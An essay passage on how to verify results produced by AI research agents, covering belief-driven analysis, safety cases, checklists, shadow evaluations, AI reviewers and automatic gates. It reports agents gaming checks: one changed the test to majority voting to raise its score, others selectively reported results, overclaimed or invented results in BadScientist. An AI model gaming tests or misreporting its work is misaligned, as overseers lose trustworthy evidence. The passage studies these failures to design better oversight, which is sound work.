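Another option is to give the same question to agents with opposite beliefs and see whether the evidence leads them to the same conclusion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tried this on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a paragraph stating a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported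 one.

Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results then diverged. An agent with an anti-immigration belief accepted an early negative result as evidence, while one with a pro-immigration belief treated a near-identical result as a distortion to correct. The agents also widened the gap by choosing which result to report. On the immigration question, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

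Miao and colleagues also ran a null case, shuffling the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes. The agents' conclusions still differed in the direction of their beliefs, but the gap was about 40% as large as before. Reviewers could not reliably detect the problem from the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human reviewers agreed on 31 of a sample of 40. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise found that agents with different outlooks reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

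In a safety assessment, one group of agents could argue that a system is safe and another that it is scheming. If both reports passed review, the developer would know that the evidence does not settle the question. If the groups agreed, the result would be harder to interpret, because both might share a flaw.

Miao and colleagues also suggest running many agents to map the defensible analyses, then calculating an *m-value*, the probability that a defensible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the results reported by the human teams, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%, where only 5% would be expected if the teams had picked defensible analyses at random. Each agent's analysis cost about $1.68, so the method is affordable for questions that come with a dataset, but the question of whether a system is scheming usually doesn't come with one.

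### Breaking the question into parts

A developer could also divide a safety assessment into claims small enough to check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an assessment. It divides a claim about a system's safety into narrower claims until each rests on evidence, and gives a reason why the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one. It concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

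Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the parts still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. Putting the parts back together is also hard, because a safety assessment combines probabilities, so its conclusion doesn't follow just because every step is right, as it would in a logical proof. Someone who checked each of the ten studies in the earlier example separately might approve them all without noticing the assumption they share.

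Safety-case engineers have proposed drawing a network that shows which evidence depends on which assumptions. This helps with dependencies that somebody has recognised. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to examine closely. A second agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. Neither proposal comes with a trial on a real safety assessment.

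### Evaluating the process as well as the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case about a year earlier. He points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. Reviewers who cannot fully check an agent's research could likewise study the agent, by testing it on tasks with known answers and using interpretability tools to look for evidence of its aims. For example, if an agent trained on easy physics problems remains reliable on harder ones, it may also be reliable on problems too hard for people to check.

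This could help with correlated evidence, because a study of the agent need not share the assumptions of the agent's own research. But Bowkis and colleagues say nobody can directly confirm the last step, from problems people can check to those they cannot. Carlsmith accepts that a scheming agent could manipulate the behavioural evidence, and treats detecting scheming as a separate and especially important task.

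Carlsmith also argues for starting with research that experiments can test. Agents could then run many experiments on ways of judging the remaining conceptual work, which people can currently evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Anthropic's measurable tasks fit this strategy. The older *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* expresses the same hope, based on the principle that evaluating research is easier than producing it. A commenter on the institute's note adds that people also struggle with alignment when they have no measurable goal, so measurement is needed whoever does the research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a copy of Carlsmith's essay, objects that work on AI capabilities is eventually judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

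The two sides disagree less about experiments than about whether people can reliably combine the resulting evidence. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this themselves to build the first trustworthy AI alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think a fatal error could go unnoticed at this step. More successes on measurable tasks will not resolve the disagreement if they all depend on the same assumption.

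Both propose testing whether people can judge such work with AI help. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then checking whether an AI's help lets people find the mistakes they had missed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of alignment papers while another searches for them. Including some collections with no planted errors would also measure false alarms.

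## Reporting rules and who should enforce them

When a result does have a score, journals and conferences could require authors to run the checks and report them. Some already ask for a few of these checks. In *REFORMS* (2023), Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues proposed a checklist of 32 questions for researchers who use machine learning to support a scientific claim. An earlier survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, had found that most checklists then in use covered a single field and did not address leakage. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the REFORMS checklist, and *Science Advances* published the final version in 2024.

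The machine learning conference NeurIPS has its own checklist, which authors must submit with their papers. The two lists differ in what they ask for:

| Topic | REFORMS | NeurIPS checklist (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Justify the choice; explain how they were trained and tuned | No question |
| Tuning | How the authors chose the settings and the reported model | How the authors chose the settings |
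| Repetition | Uncertainty estimates and how the authors calculated them | Error bars or similar |
| Leakage | Three questions | No question |
| Ablations | No question | No question |
| Failed attempts | No question | Guidance asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments |

Neither list has an item that directly covers how many variants the authors tried. REFORMS also excludes research that aims to improve machine learning methods, which is what most AI research agents do today. Ding and colleagues have proposed a checklist specifically for research agents. For each disclosure, it lists the failure the disclosure should expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept.

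Rules for AI-written papers have mostly been about disclosure. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and the reviewers, asked how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI. Readers can learn from the answers who did the work, but not whether the baseline was fair.

### Whether checklists change what researchers do

The main evidence comes from NeurIPS. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results, according to Kapoor and colleagues. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose above 75%. But there was no control group, and that same year the conference adopted a separate policy encouraging authors to submit code, so the checklist's effect is unknown. The figure also covers only whether authors supplied materials, and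 there seems to be no evidence that a checklist has led anyone to tune a baseline or run an ablation. Gaps in the code were still common in the 2025 papers that Iversen and colleagues audited.

Authors often break promises that nobody checks. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request, and 93% did not. Thorough checking is slow, however. Two editors of a journal's special issue tried to reproduce all 12 of its papers before publication. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had succeeded with 7.

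### Expert authors as reviewers

Ordinary peer review is too inconsistent to enforce reporting rules reliably. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

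*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an alternative called *shadow evaluation*. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS but not yet public, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

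The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that warns when new data have made such a model less accurate. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent instead recommended another detector, which Nguyen considered close to published work. This detector beat two rival methods on artificial changes to the data, but the agent had written its own version of one rival even though the original code was public. On real changes, the detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with those rivals.

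The other paper examined whether researchers can split a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by editing its weights. The reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent had hand-picked the five traits. The agent trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary, which could exaggerate the effect. The paper also lacked a control trained on ordinary instructions. At equal capacity, editing weights was no better than steering activations, so Africa could not see what problem the new method solved.

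Most of these complaints concern comparators, controls and the scope of the claims. The researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in the final papers, and both reviewers said the papers adequately addressed their limitations.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers during the work, and those reviewers had also made many of the same criticisms. One AI reviewer of the detector paper pointed out that the agent had tested its own reimplementations instead of the released code. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with a better design. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

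Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The project team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, though that agent did find a dataset with real changes. Stronger models have appeared since.

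The reviews are valuable because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Nguyen knew from experience that the agent's signals do not work, and that a few failures do not prove that no signal could work. Each review takes an expert days, so this method suits a few important claims, or a random sample of the rest.

### Language models as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every paper, but they can notice a problem and fail to act on it. In *BadScientist* (2025), an agent wrote papers with invented results, without running any real experiments. One tactic was to choose only baselines that made the supposed method look good. Language models reviewed the papers and would have accepted many of them, often after raising concerns about their integrity.

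Few studies directly measure how often AI reviewers miss a weak baseline. The closest figure from 2026 is the 45% success rate at detecting an inflated baseline in the test by Wang and colleagues. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' own review tool never accepted a draft, but this is weak evidence that the tool reviews well, because both papers were bad and the test had no null case. The two human papers could have supplied one.

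*Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system that leaves less to the reviewer's judgement. Thirty agents write a paper together, and ordinary code checks each piece of work before another agent uses it. One agent keeps a ledger of every claim the paper may make, along with each claim's evidence and scope. The code rejects a strong comparison unless a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05.

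An AI auditor in this system caught every overclaim that the researchers had planted. Two people then read five finished papers, two from this system and three from a single agent, and still found overclaims in both groups. For example, a study that tested only logistic regression might draw a conclusion about "linear classifiers". Nguyen and Bagci then made the ledger list what each study had not tested. On the same papers, the auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the gain was only one sentence and these papers had prompted the change. The significance test does not help with weak baselines either, because a badly tuned comparator makes a significant difference easier to get.

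Using several AI judges creates another problem because even strong ones can disagree about which papers pass, as they did in the integrity checks on agents' submissions.

### Automatic gates

A *gate* is a program that does not score or accept a result until certain conditions hold. Written instructions are weaker because agents forget or ignore them. In the shadow evaluation, both papers exceeded the page limit. The researchers had also barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed to an approach too early.

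*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the company Sakana AI that uses gates throughout. Before a search begins, someone must supply a starting program, an evaluation program and a contract that fixes how the evaluation works. An agent can draft these, but separate checks then confirm that the search and final evaluations use different data. During the search, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and the criteria for success before another agent runs the experiment. The system rejects the entry if any field is missing. Anthropic's frozen method papers served a similar purpose.

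One of the tasks was to improve sparse autoencoders. Its instructions name two standard designs as comparators and give them the same activations, hardware and number of training steps as the new design. They also fix the sparsity levels, time limits and minimum number of seeds. The score is

score = min over two language models of the average of ln(e_ref / e_new)

where e_ref is the reconstruction error of the best comparator and e_new is that of the new design. A tie scores 0, and an error 10% lower in every test scores about 0.11. Because the formula takes the minimum, a gain on one language model cannot hide a loss on the other. If any case is missing or fails, the whole score becomes −100, so an agent cannot quietly drop an awkward one. The final evaluation trains the chosen design again from scratch, with new data and at least two seeds.

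Another task was to predict the next frames of a video game. The instructions require two null models, one that repeats the last frame and one that continues the current motion at constant speed. A new model qualifies only if it beats both null models and a trained reference model at each of four distances into the future.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) adds a final check. Only a separate evaluation agent sees the held-out test, and only after the search is over. An auditing agent then reads the logs of the search and evaluation agents, checks suspicious reasoning against the files, and marks the run as clean or compromised.

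Gates can enforce only the rules that someone has written down. In one of Sakana's experiments, agents had to improve how a language model trains on mathematical problems. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent also changed the test, scoring a majority vote instead of a single answer. This raised the score without improving the training, and no rule forbade it. Lange and colleagues found the change only when they inspected the programs by hand. In a separate project with an early version of the system, a draft claimed that a new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one. The human authors changed this to "performs on par" after adding proper statistics.

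A gate can also enforce a rule that is too weak. The sparse autoencoder task does not require more than two seeds per method. By the earlier formula for repeated runs, two seeds are enough to reliably detect a difference only if it is nearly three times as large as the noise.

### A form for results produced by agents

These strengths suggest a division of work. Someone who knows the field names the comparator before the search, because a program cannot check whether the choice is right. The program then withholds scores until the entries are complete, an AI auditor reads the logs, and experts review the claims that matter most.

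The form below has ten entries. The example is an invented result from a hospital where half the patients return within a month. The agent's first draft reported 84.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the hospital's existing neural network.

| Entry | Fixed before the search | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Reading doctors' notes makes the existing network more accurate, because the notes reveal who lives alone | Accuracy rises by 1.5 points; explanation withdrawn |
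| Null model | Predict the same outcome for everyone | 50.0% |
| Tuned comparator | The existing network without notes, chosen by the hospital's statistician | 81.6% on the sealed test |
| Budgets | 150 settings per method, one GPU-hour each | Both used in full |
| Number of trials | At most 150 scored variants, counted across all agents | 150 |
| Seeds | 1 to 16 for each final version | All 16 reported; noise of about 1 point |
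| Ablation of the claimed cause | Delete all mentions of living arrangements, then retune and retrain | 83.0% on the sealed test |
| Sealed test | 10,000 patients from the following year, used once for all final versions | 83.1% for the new method |
| Run identifiers | Every reported number must link to a run | 48 final runs listed |
| Failed attempts | Automatic log that the agent cannot edit | 11 crashes; 96 variants below the comparator |

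The original gain of 5.2 points came from comparing the best of 150 validation scores with the score of an untuned network. On the sealed test the gain is 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9 if one method is right and the other wrong for a tenth of the patients. So the notes seem to help. But deleting the mentions of living arrangements made almost no difference, so the agent has to drop its explanation, unless other phrases in the notes reveal the same information.

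Negative claims need the same entries. An agent reporting that no signal works should list which signals it tried, how well it tuned them, and the smallest effect its tests could have detected. The form should also let an agent report that it has no finding. The shadow evaluation required the agent with the failed detector to produce a paper, which may have pushed it towards a sweeping negative conclusion.

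### What the form costs

The search used 150 training runs. The form adds these:

| Extra work | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning the comparator | 150 |
| 16 seeds for each of three final versions | 48 |
| Retuning after the ablation | 20 |
| Total | 218 |

The whole project therefore takes 368 runs, about two and a half times as many as the search alone. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra runs cost $436. That is affordable here, but the same ratio would be a serious burden for a model that takes a week to train.

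Most of the extra runs are for tuning the comparator, which other projects can reuse. A second finding tested against the same comparator, on the same kind of data, would need only 52 extra runs, about a third as many as the search used. The order of the work also matters, because if the comparator matches the new method after 20 settings, the agent can withdraw the claim and skip the remaining runs.

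A sealed evaluation takes little time compared with the search. In three of Sakana's tasks, the time limit for the final evaluation is 10% to 15% of the limit for 20 search evaluations, though these evaluations use few seeds.

### Objections to the form

Researchers with little money could still publish under such rules without filling in every entry, provided that the form shows which entries are empty and they make a correspondingly weaker claim. A single run with no tuned baseline can support "this may be worth trying", but not "this is better". Larger organisations could also publish tuned baselines for others to use.

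Authors may also tick boxes without doing the work. Reviewers have little reason to look closely, since a "no" on the NeurIPS checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. The form reduces this problem by asking for numbers and run identifiers, which a program can look up, instead of a yes or no. But someone can still tune a comparator 150 times over a range of settings that never includes a good one.

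If developers reward agents for completed forms, agents may also learn to submit whatever gets accepted, including comparators that look respectable but are easy to beat. Having someone else choose the comparator would stop agents from picking weak ones. Enforcers could also rerun a random sample of trials without warning and keep some of their checks secret. Developers should not use the results of those checks in training, or the checks will gradually stop working. Even with these measures, an agent could still find a gap, as the majority voting in Sakana's experiment showed.

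The last objection is that good ideas often start out weak. Even an equal number of trials favours an established rival. Strict gates could make agents even quicker to abandon ambitious ideas, which was already a fault in the shadow evaluation. The form should therefore restrict only what an agent may claim, leaving it free to explore. An agent could keep working on a method that loses to the comparator and, if the runs support it, report that the method loses but improves faster with more data. The log of failed attempts would also help, because another researcher could see which versions the agent had tried and how little it had tuned each one.
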